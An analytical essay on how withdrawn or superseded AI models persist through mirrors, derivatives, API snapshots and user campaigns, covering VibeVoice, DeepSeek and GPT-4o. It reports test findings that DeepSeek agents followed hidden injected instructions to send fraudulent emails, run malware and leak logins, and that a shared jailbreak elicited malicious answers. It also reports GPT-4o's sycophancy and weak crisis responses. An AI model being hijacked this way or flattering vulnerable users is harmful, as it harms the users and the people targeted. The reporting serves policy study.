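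On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, which turns text into long conversations between realistic voices and can imitate a real person's voice from a short recording. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the code for generating speech after discovering that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). It also took down the larger of the two speech models, while the smaller one stayed on Hugging Face.

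Volunteers had already saved the code and the weights. According to a timeline in a community copy on GitHub (2025), they made the backup on 4 September, after Microsoft had removed the original. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* dates the removal a day later, to 5 September, and the upload of the surviving copy of the larger model to 4 September. Either way, volunteers made the backup within a day of the removal. AEmotion Studio, which makes software that uses VibeVoice, has since combined the larger model and the missing code in one download. Another user offers the larger model in compressed form (Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*).

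AEmotion Studio says its copy keeps two of Microsoft's precautions, a spoken notice that AI generated the audio and an inaudible watermark. Microsoft's other listed safeguard, logging requests to detect abuse, cannot work the same way on a private computer because a weight file cannot send logs to Microsoft.

The most recent case is Mage-Flow, which generates and edits images. Microsoft (2026) released the weights on 22 July and had removed them from Hugging Face by about the end of the month. One user who had downloaded the weights put an unmodified copy back online, with fingerprints so that others could check it (M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*). This user offers to delete the copy if a rights holder asks, so Microsoft could probably get it removed. But it would still have to find the other copies, including the compressed files that Comfy-Org repackaged for a popular image-making program (Comfy-Org,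 *Mage-Flow*).

M-vdBerg gives no reason for Microsoft's removal of Mage-Flow. People with copies learned, at most, that a page had gone, which may mean a dangerous fault, a legal problem or a tidy-up. Even a developer that cannot reach the copies can publish its reason for withdrawing a model, as a carmaker does in a recall letter, and conscientious holders would then know whether to stop using it.

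### Can pressure on hosts replace a recall?

Most people who use an open-weight model get it through a company, either by downloading the file from a hub or by paying a cloud host to run it. Governments could therefore limit a model's use by regulating these companies. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a ban could cut off most ordinary use of a dangerous model, even though copies would survive. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was writing in Tech Policy Press about a voluntary US safety review that apparently leaves out open-weight models.

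MacCarthy argues that a safety assessment has little force unless the government can ban a model that fails it, which means restricting weights that are already public. Many people think this is impossible. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and copyright infringement knowing that some people will break the law, and that these bans still do good. He says that people who want a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. In his view, some people would still use the model illegally, but ordinary companies would not. He concedes that US law cannot easily reach hosts and users abroad, and he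 proposes cooperating with other governments, particularly China's.

The five withdrawals are consistent with his view, because in each one the developer acted alone and no government ordered hosts to remove the copies. Some of the hosts could easily have ended access if required to. GitHub's response to Meta's letter, which included removing the forks along with the original, suggests how fast a large platform can act when it accepts a legal claim.

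A ban would have to cover many hosts at once, as Civitai's experience shows. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A national law could bar these models from both sites, but it would be harder to enforce against foreign hosts such as the Chinese platform GitCode, which hosts a copy of Microsoft's VibeVoice documentation (GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*).

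Somebody who downloaded the model before the ban can keep it and share it without a hub or a cloud company, so MacCarthy overstates his case when he says bad actors would have to go through one. Whether people can run it on their own hardware depends largely on its size. The compressed VibeVoice needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory and Mage-Flow about 20, so either fits on a single high-end gaming card. The largest WizardLM-2 has roughly 141 billion weights, which take up about 280 gigabytes uncompressed. Running it at that size takes several specialised processors, which most people would have to rent. Pressure on cloud companies therefore has more effect on the largest models, which also tend to be the most capable, although compression reduces this effect.

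A ban would also affect people who run models privately for good reasons. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, spoke against restricting American access to Chinese models after attackers broke into the company's systems in 2026. His staff had used an open model to help stop the attack because they could not let sensitive data leave their own computers. The American company Nvidia had released this model, a modified version of a Chinese one, according to 国际在线's Chinese-language report *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026). A ban on only the Chinese original would have missed this version, while a ban that included all derived models would have taken away a tool the defenders relied on.

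A broad ban would be very disruptive because Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face (Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*). MacCarthy calls banning open models in general "a terrible idea" and would ban only those that fail a safety assessment. In mid-October the US government was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchasing, and had not imposed a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

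MacCarthy is right about people who use a model through somebody else's service. If a company pays a cloud host for WizardLM-2, or builds an app that fetches Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a hub, a ban that hosts obeyed would force it to change models. He is probably right about most casual downloaders too, provided hosts remove the mirrors and compressed copies along with the original page. If hosts delete only the original, these people go to the next search result, as aki0327 did.

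NTIA and Özcan and colleagues are right about people who already have the file and a machine to run it on, and about anyone determined enough to get it from them or from a host abroad. No host can switch off a business's private copies, but a business that fears the law may delete them if a government tells it to.

How much the remaining copies matter depends on the fault. If a model gives users bad medical advice, moving 90% of them to a better one prevents most of the harm. If the danger is that somebody will use the model to make a biological weapon, the other 10% may include the person who would do it. MacCarthy is concerned with dangers of this second kind, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A ban would still stop some would-be attackers who lack the skill or patience to find a copy, but pressure on hosts is much better suited to the ordinary faults that developers correct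 from one version to the next.

It would work less well on users who like the flawed version. Users who liked GPT-4o had to campaign for its return because only OpenAI could restore it. If its weights had been public, they could have looked for a host that still ran it.

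## Continued use and adaptation of old open-weight models

Old weights cause harm only when somebody runs them or builds something from them, which is harder to observe than whether the files are still online. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that no central source of data shows how far an open model has spread. Researchers have to infer a model's use from its downloads, the number of new models built from it, and the usage that hosting companies report.

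### How long people keep taking up a model

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, adapted an equation that other researchers had used to describe how scientific papers gather citations. It gives the number of fine-tuned models, meaning models that people have made by training the original further, that exist t months after a release:

c(t) = e^(λ · Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1

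Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. For each model, μ sets how soon people take it up, σ how slowly their interest fades, and λ how attractive it is overall. Because Φ never exceeds 1, the total levels off at e^λ − 1. In a hypothetical example where λ is 5 and μ and σ are both 1, the model has 14 fine-tuned versions after three months, 50 after six, 104 after a year and 137 after two years, and never more than 147. Almost 30% of the versions appear after the first year, when the developer has probably released a better model.

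The curve fits most models well, although sudden jumps in popularity produce absurd values for a minority. It is much less reliable as a forecast. From the first 20 days of downloads of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, Bhandari and colleagues projected 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 24.8 million by 23 May 2026, sixteen months after the release. The equation also covers only new adoption, as a running total that cannot fall, so it cannot show how many people have stopped using a model.

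People lose interest in open models quickly. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, found that some communities on Hugging Face last, while others are "nomadic" and move from one release to the next. Hugging Face (2026), drawing on their work, found that engagement with a model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. But software can keep downloading a model long after people stop discussing it. Choksi and colleagues argue that the lack of lasting communities makes open models harder to govern. An abandoned model still runs, but fewer people are around to notice a fault or warn others.

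The table uses Lambert and Brand's list of the most downloaded models to compare some models with a later one of similar size and purpose from the same developer. The figures are millions of downloads from each model's release to 23 May 2026.

| Older version | Downloads | Newer version | Downloads | Older version's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.2 | 76% |
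| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 | Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 58.7 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.3 | 65% |
| Mistral-Large-2407 | 5.0 | Mistral-Large-2411 | 4.9 | 51% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.0 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 | 22% |

The older version has more downloads in five of the seven pairs, though only slightly more in the case of Mistral Large. Part of the lead comes from having been available longer. Mistral's v0.2 came out about five months before v0.3, and if both had been downloaded at the same steady rate, v0.2 would have about 1.2 times as many downloads. It has nearly 1.9 times as many, so many people or automated systems probably kept downloading v0.2 after its replacement came out. In the case of Llama 3.1, the new version displaced the old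 one. By August 2026, no model released that year had reached the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so a test program that fetches a model ten times a day adds ten downloads a day, while a company that copies the model to its own servers once and uses it to answer a million customers adds only one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems and note that people also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese hub ModelScope.

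Download totals also depend on the counting method. AI World reports more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, in a single later year. Lambert and Brand count 476 million downloads for the entire Llama family up to March 2026. Both figures come from Hugging Face data, but AI World includes repeated downloads by the same user, while Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the older records and tracked only the main models.

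Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, which let them count each user at most once a day. Even so, models from before 2023 drew a disproportionate number of downloads. They attribute this to outdated software that loads models automatically without really using them. For example, automatic tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloaded a tiny model called OPT-125M. To exclude such traffic, the researchers counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

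That filter makes sense for measuring popularity, but it is useless for measuring persistence because it removes genuine use of old models, such as a product that still depends on a model from 2022, along with test scripts that nobody remembered to switch off. The two look much the same in the records.

Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, but other people uploaded it again, and the filter treated their copies as new models because the pages were new. One copy accounted for 2.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and an archive copy accounted for 1.1%. Their combined share was larger than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single model of that year. Automatic downloads surely account for some of this, but the deletion did not end demand for the 2022 model.

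Figures from hosting companies come closer to measuring actual use. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosted models, gave Lambert and Brand monthly data on how much text its ten busiest open models processed. Meta's share of that text fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Downloads of Meta's Llama models did not collapse in the same way, and people kept making new models from them.

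Customers who pay per request can often switch models by changing a name in their software, which may be why OpenRouter's users left so fast. The "zero" means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. Longpre and colleagues also considered OpenRouter but rejected it as unrepresentative, because its users favour models that they cannot easily get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand reply, in effect, that every available measure of use follows the download figures closely. That is good support for their main finding, that Chinese models have overtaken American ones, but it does not show how many people still run a particular old version.

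### Derivative models and inherited faults

An old model can also persist through newer models built from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants. The paper finds that models in the same family resemble each other significantly.

Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in March 2026. By the summer there were 151,448, and 180 to 210 more were appearing each day, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. People also keep adapting older model families. Llama accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, although Meta had released few models in the previous year.

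What a derivative inherits depends on how somebody made it.

Further training adjusts the old weights using new examples, and it mostly changes the behaviour those examples cover. If a law firm trains a model on contracts, the model should get better at contracts but will probably keep any tendency to invent medical facts, because nothing in the new examples corrected it. Further training can also weaken good behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, because that behaviour is stored in the same weights. Many people leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on file, called an adapter. An adapter usually works properly only with the weights it was made for, so its users have a reason to keep the old model.

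Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same internal structure, without any training. If the weights are averaged, for example, a weight of 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in the other becomes 0.5. A fault that only one parent model has may weaken, but a fault in both will probably survive, and parents often share faults because they come from the same original. Longpre and colleagues found that merged models made up 1.3% of downloads in 2025 in their sample of popular models, down from 3.8% in 2023.

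Compressed models keep more of the original's faults than other adaptations do, because compression barely changes the model. The evidence for this is mainly about abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this version could still reproduce the developer's published scores in science and mathematics. Compression that preserves a model's abilities very likely preserves most of its faults too. This matters more each year, because compressed models' share of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

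In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The new model may contain none of the old one's weights, but it picks up whatever appears in those outputs, including mistakes and slant. If the outputs cover only mathematics, it will learn little of the old model's political slant from them. The new model also keeps faults from its own earlier training.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. The one it built on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1. That model may have inherited faults from both families, and DeepSeek's later update to R1 did not change it.

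### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

In September 2025 CAISI published tests comparing three DeepSeek models (the original R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 sets of tasks. CAISI ran the weights on its own computers instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so the results describe the models themselves, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. Anyone who runs the same weights without adding protection should expect the same weaknesses.

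The worst of these involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by getting it to follow instructions hidden in a message or document it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

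With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Its job includes assessing "adversary" AI, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". Its choice of comparisons therefore calls for caution, but a biased choice of tests would not easily explain gaps of 94% to 8%. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights, so open weights alone do not explain these faults.

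R1-0528 was the most secure of the three models, which means that the update was an improvement on the original R1, if a modest one. It was also much more capable. These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved, from a later CAISI evaluation:

| Task | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
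| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 |

The update was worse than R1 on censorship. In December 2025 CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and when questioned in Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Someone asking about Chinese history therefore had a reason to keep using R1, even though the update was better for programming. Anyone worried about cyberattacks might also prefer that attackers keep using R1, which solved fewer than half as many hacking exercises as its update. Newer weights can be more dangerous for deliberate misuse because they are more capable.

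DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model it had tested so far, about eight months behind the American frontier, but published no results on hijacking or jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak people had shared on social media for the previous version, V3.2, worked on V4 Pro without changes. Upgrading therefore left at least one old fault in place.

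A developer can reduce such faults and still release its weights. In July 2026, CAISI tried publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, a model from DeepSeek's competitor Z.ai, and none worked. The model still did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks. A company whose agents run on an old DeepSeek model could therefore have corrected the hijacking fault by changing supplier, but it would have had to think of that itself.

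DeepSeek has left its older models available, and in May 2026 Hugging Face still offered the original R1 and V3 as well as their updates. Lambert and Brand also found that adoption of V3.2 was slow. In the months after its release, its downloads stayed below the level that marks the ten most popular models of its size. R1's total does not show when people downloaded it, however, and many must have done so in the excitement of early 2025, before any update existed. The update was never downloaded as widely as the original, but these figures do not show how many people still run R1.

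### The House chairs and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had received documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. She also reports the chairs' warning that once such models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

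The foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares AI to telecoms equipment. American phone companies bought cheap equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, and replacing it has taken years and a $5 billion programme that Congress had to fund. The chairs believe that AI is following the same pattern, though they write that replacing the derivatives of AI models "can take months of work".

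Replacing a model is easier than replacing a phone company's radios in that nobody has to climb a tower. A company that rents a model from a cloud host can try another the same afternoon, although testing it properly takes longer. But a phone company knows where its radios are, while a business may have no idea that a product it bought contains a renamed derivative of a Chinese model. The chairs' first finding is that much of this use is hard to track. If each product takes months of work and nobody has listed the products, replacing the models across the whole economy could well take years.

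The report also has an openly political purpose. It was announced in a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), and one group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The chairs object to the models largely because of who made them, so they would still object to a new DeepSeek version that fixed every fault found in CAISI's tests. Their report is better evidence that companies struggle to find and replace the models they depend on than that those models are flawed.

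### Repair by outsiders

Because the weights are public, developers cannot recall them, but outsiders can examine and repair them. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models on its own servers without asking DeepSeek, and other researchers can run their own tests on the same weights. Outside testing also corrects and adds to what developers report about their own models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was level with one released eight months earlier. Z.ai had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hijacking or safeguards before CAISI measured them.

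Outsiders can also fix the flaws they find. In February 2025, about a month after R1 came out, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China. DeepSeek was unlikely to make that correction itself because it has to comply with Chinese law. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission, and it published the corrected weights for anyone to use.

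Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for GPT-4o. Anyone with the skill and computing power can repair an open-weight model, even if the developer disagrees that there is a fault or has stopped maintaining the model. Users of the repaired version also keep most of what they liked about the original, which is an advantage over moving to a new version and having to accept whatever else the developer has changed.

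Third-party repairs have limits too. Perplexity's training addressed censorship, and there is no reason to think it made R1 harder to hijack. Perplexity also started from the original R1, so R1 1776 lacked the capability and security gains that DeepSeek made three months later in R1-0528. That update was more heavily censored, so someone would have had to repeat Perplexity's work on it to combine those gains with reduced censorship.

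A repair also protects only the people who adopt it, and few R1 users seem to have switched to R1 1776. It is not among the ten most downloaded models of more than 250 billion weights on Lambert and Brand's list, where the tenth has 3.8 million downloads. If they considered R1 1776, it has at most about 15% as many downloads as R1. But they may have left it out, because they concentrated on the main models of established developers. Some people who downloaded R1 1776 may also never have used R1.

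Even so, the number is probably low, because the repaired model has a different name and publisher, and the original's page is still up. Many users would also never notice the fault. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, agreed with only 7% of the party's talking points in English, so an English-speaking programmer could use such a model every day without noticing a problem.

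Hosting companies know how many requests each version receives. If they published those figures, researchers could see whether requests for R1 fell when R1 1776 and R1-0528 appeared, though the figures would not include requests to private copies.

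## GPT-4o: removed, restored and removed again

Unlike Microsoft with WizardLM-2, OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so it could remove the model for every ChatGPT user at once. It did so on 7 August 2025. Within days it restored the model for paying users, who kept it for another six months, and it will sell versions of the model to other companies until January 2027.

### Removal and return

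OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. According to the dates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, only the original ChatGPT model had been the default for longer.

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's release notes that day listed eight older models, including GPT-4o, that ChatGPT would drop when GPT-5 arrived. ChatGPT would continue users' old GPT-4o conversations with GPT-5. Willison pointed out that there was "no deprecation period at all". However, companies that used GPT-4o through the API kept access to it.

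OpenAI reversed the decision in stages. On 8 August Sam Altman told users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. In an X post the same day (reproduced in Willison, 2025), he said OpenAI would watch usage as it considered how long to offer older models. Over the weekend GPT-4o reappeared for Plus subscribers who switched on a "show legacy models" setting, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. VentureBeat reported that on 12 August OpenAI put it back in the ordinary menu on all the main paid plans, including those for businesses and universities. Free users did not get it back.

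On 12 August, Altman also promised that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed GPT-4o again. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that he had already called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a similar commitment in an interview (*ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). Neither man promised to keep the model, though Altman's remark about watching usage suggested that it would stay as long as enough people chose it.

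### The second removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. The #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking its promise of plenty of notice, and the accusation is hard to dismiss. Users had 15 days, while Platformer had suggested the previous August that people deserve at least several months to move from one model to another.

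In the announcement, OpenAI also gave its fullest account of why it had restored the model. Some Plus and Pro subscribers had said that they needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons for retiring it now. First, it had used this feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Second, almost everybody had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring old models would let OpenAI concentrate on the ones most people used.

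OpenAI did not mention sycophancy, mental health or its own tests, in which clinicians had found that GPT-4o responded worse than GPT-5 in a crisis. Entrepreneur listed the wrongful death lawsuits among the company's reasons, but OpenAI did not. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Roon later deleted the post, which Wu quotes.

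Safety concerns may well have influenced the decision, and a company facing lawsuits over a product has good reason to be careful about what it says about it. But by OpenAI's own account, it removed the flawed model from ChatGPT because few people used it. The announcement gives no reason for removing GPT-4o that would have applied if the model had stayed popular.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, 641 days after its launch and 190 days after GPT-5 replaced it. Wu's count of 641 days includes the few days in August when no ChatGPT user could choose the model. Free users lost access after 451 days. OpenAI retired the original GPT-5, which was also out of date by then, from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o.

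Businesses, schools and universities could still use GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT's voice and image features would not change. These features run on models with a base similar to GPT-4o's, but OpenAI counts them as different models.

### How many people is 0.1%?

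OpenAI put the remaining use of GPT-4o at 0.1% but did not say how many people that was. Press estimates ranged from about 100,000 to about 800,000 because journalists disagreed about what the 0.1% was a share of.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied the 0.1% share to ChatGPT's daily users, whom she put at 100 million, and got 100,000 GPT-4o users. An estimate of 800,000 requires a base of 800 million, which is close to ChatGPT's number of weekly users. That number was already 700 million in August 2025.

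OpenAI's phrase "each day" fits a percentage of daily users better, but 100 million is about the fewest daily users ChatGPT could have had. If each of its 700 million weekly users came on only one day a week, it would have averaged 100 million users a day. If they all came every day, it would have had 700 million. So 0.1% of daily users was between 100,000 and 700,000 people, and slightly more at both ends if ChatGPT had grown since August. If the average user came on three days a week, there would have been 300 million users a day, and 300,000 of them would have chosen GPT-4o. A few hundred thousand is therefore more likely than 100,000.

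A daily figure also undercounts the model's total users. Someone who talked to GPT-4o only on Sundays would be counted on one day in seven.

Campaigners objected that the 0.1% figure was a poor measure of demand. The petition *Save GPT-4o* points out that free users could not choose the model, and says that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. Both complaints are reasonable. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. OpenAI decided which model was the default and who could choose another, then cited the number who chose GPT-4o as a reason to retire it.

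Even so, 2% is a small minority, and the objection does not change how many people were still using the old model. That number matters more for safety than the percentage. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If that rate held for GPT-4o's remaining users, it would mean 150 people a week out of 100,000, or 1,200 out of 800,000. The rate may have been different for them, because many had chosen the model for emotional support.

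### The versions left in the API

Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT did not affect the API, where OpenAI sold the model under several names and has ended them one at a time. The table lists the two removals from ChatGPT and the API dates, which come from successive versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

| Version or service | OpenAI gave notice | End of access | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
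| ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

The `chatgpt-4o-latest` endpoint was the one closest to what people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI was closing only this endpoint, although VentureBeat reported the announcement as the end of API access to GPT-4o. OpenAI recommended moving to `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`, which it then shut down on 23 July 2026. Developers who followed the advice had to move again after about five months.

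The difference between this endpoint and the dated snapshots matters for judging how long GPT-4o's faults persisted. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to turn the improved version then in ChatGPT into a dated model. It never did, according to Wu, and the newest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is still the one from November 2024. The versions that OpenAI sells until January 2027 are therefore older than the sycophantic updates of spring 2025. The GPT-4o that most of the campaign's supporters knew in its last year, and that OpenAI compared with GPT-5 at launch, stopped being generally available on 17 February 2026.

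The 2024 snapshots have not been shown to be free of those faults, though. OpenAI never gave them the training against sycophancy that it gave GPT-5, and some of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o as it behaved before the April 2025 update. They are best treated as earlier versions whose record is less certain.

The last two snapshots got about half the six months' notice that OpenAI's policy promises. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the shortfall. The policy allows shorter notice for safety reasons. If that was the reason, saying so would have helped companies still running the model decide how quickly to switch.

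By November OpenAI had removed the May 2024 snapshot, whose shutdown date had passed, from its list of upcoming shutdowns. It still listed the other two for 14 January and recommended GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, in their place. It also listed the original GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o, for shutdown on 11 December. Unless the dates change, GPT-4o will remain available in the API for 34 days after that.

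Even then, a few customers may keep it by buying dedicated capacity. Related models with GPT-4o in their names, which transcribe speech or hold spoken conversations, shut down on separate dates in January and February.

Many of the companies still calling GPT-4o through the API probably have no attachment to it. Digital Matters advises website owners to look for chatbots and plugins set up in 2024 or 2025 and not touched since, and warns that the model's name may be stored in a database, where a search of the code will miss it. GPT-4o stayed in those places because nobody was responsible for changing it, much as old open-weight models stay in software that downloads them automatically.

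### Substitutes for a retired model

Willison had predicted in August 2025 that some ChatGPT users might move to other chat services that ran GPT-4o through the API. One service for people who missed the model, just4o.chat, has its users accept a list of risks. Such a list may protect the operator in court, but it does not make the replies safer, and the people most in danger from the model are poorly able to judge those risks. The service's users also lose a protection they had in ChatGPT, the only place where OpenAI switches sensitive conversations to safer models.

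Developers of companion apps also depended on the model. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer wrote that GPT-4o had been essential for characters that keep the same personality over many conversations. In this developer's tests, the proposed replacements refused more requests and used a narrower vocabulary. Some of those refusals may have been corrections OpenAI intended, but the post does not give examples that would settle this.

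Other users tried to make their own imitations of GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez found people who were setting them up on their own computers and using the original model, through the API, to train them. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* announced guides for building one at home from open-weight models.

In a small-scale form of distillation, a user gathers GPT-4o's replies, from saved conversations or new API prompts, and trains a small open-weight model on them until its answers sound similar.

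A new model trained on affectionate conversations in which GPT-4o agreed with everything will learn to be affectionate and to agree. Unless the training examples include conversations with people in crisis, how the model responds to them will probably depend mostly on the open model it was built on. After 17 February 2026, people could gather new examples through the API only from the 2024 snapshots, which were not the model that many of them missed.

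Such a copy does not contain GPT-4o's weights, so it is not a case of GPT-4o staying in use. But GPT-4o's sycophancy could persist in the copy, which OpenAI did not make and cannot withdraw. The number of people who went this far is unknown but probably small, since training and running a model at home takes skill, money and patience.

### The campaign for the weights

Most supporters of GPT-4o simply wanted it back. The largest petition, *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*, dates from April 2025, before the first removal. It passed 20,000 signatures after OpenAI announced the second removal and had 23,930 on 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with placards and several hundred paper cranes.

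When it became clear that OpenAI would not change its mind about ChatGPT, campaigners began asking for the model's weights. The petition *Save GPT-4o*, which opened on 2 February, proposed releasing them under a licence for non-commercial research. It had 472 signatures in October. *Open Source GPT-4o* had 1,234 on 14 February, the day after the retirement, according to Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*. As a precedent, Damore cited Elon Musk's company xAI, which published the weights of its model Grok-1 in 2024 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use.

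These numbers are small compared with those of the petition for restored access. Most people who liked GPT-4o wanted to use it in ChatGPT. Weights they could not run themselves would have been little use to them until another company offered to run the model.

In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by a digital rights organisation in Austria, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0. It argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action in its August 2024 safety report. The coalition asked OpenAI to at least promise publicly not to delete the weights if it was not ready to decide on a release.

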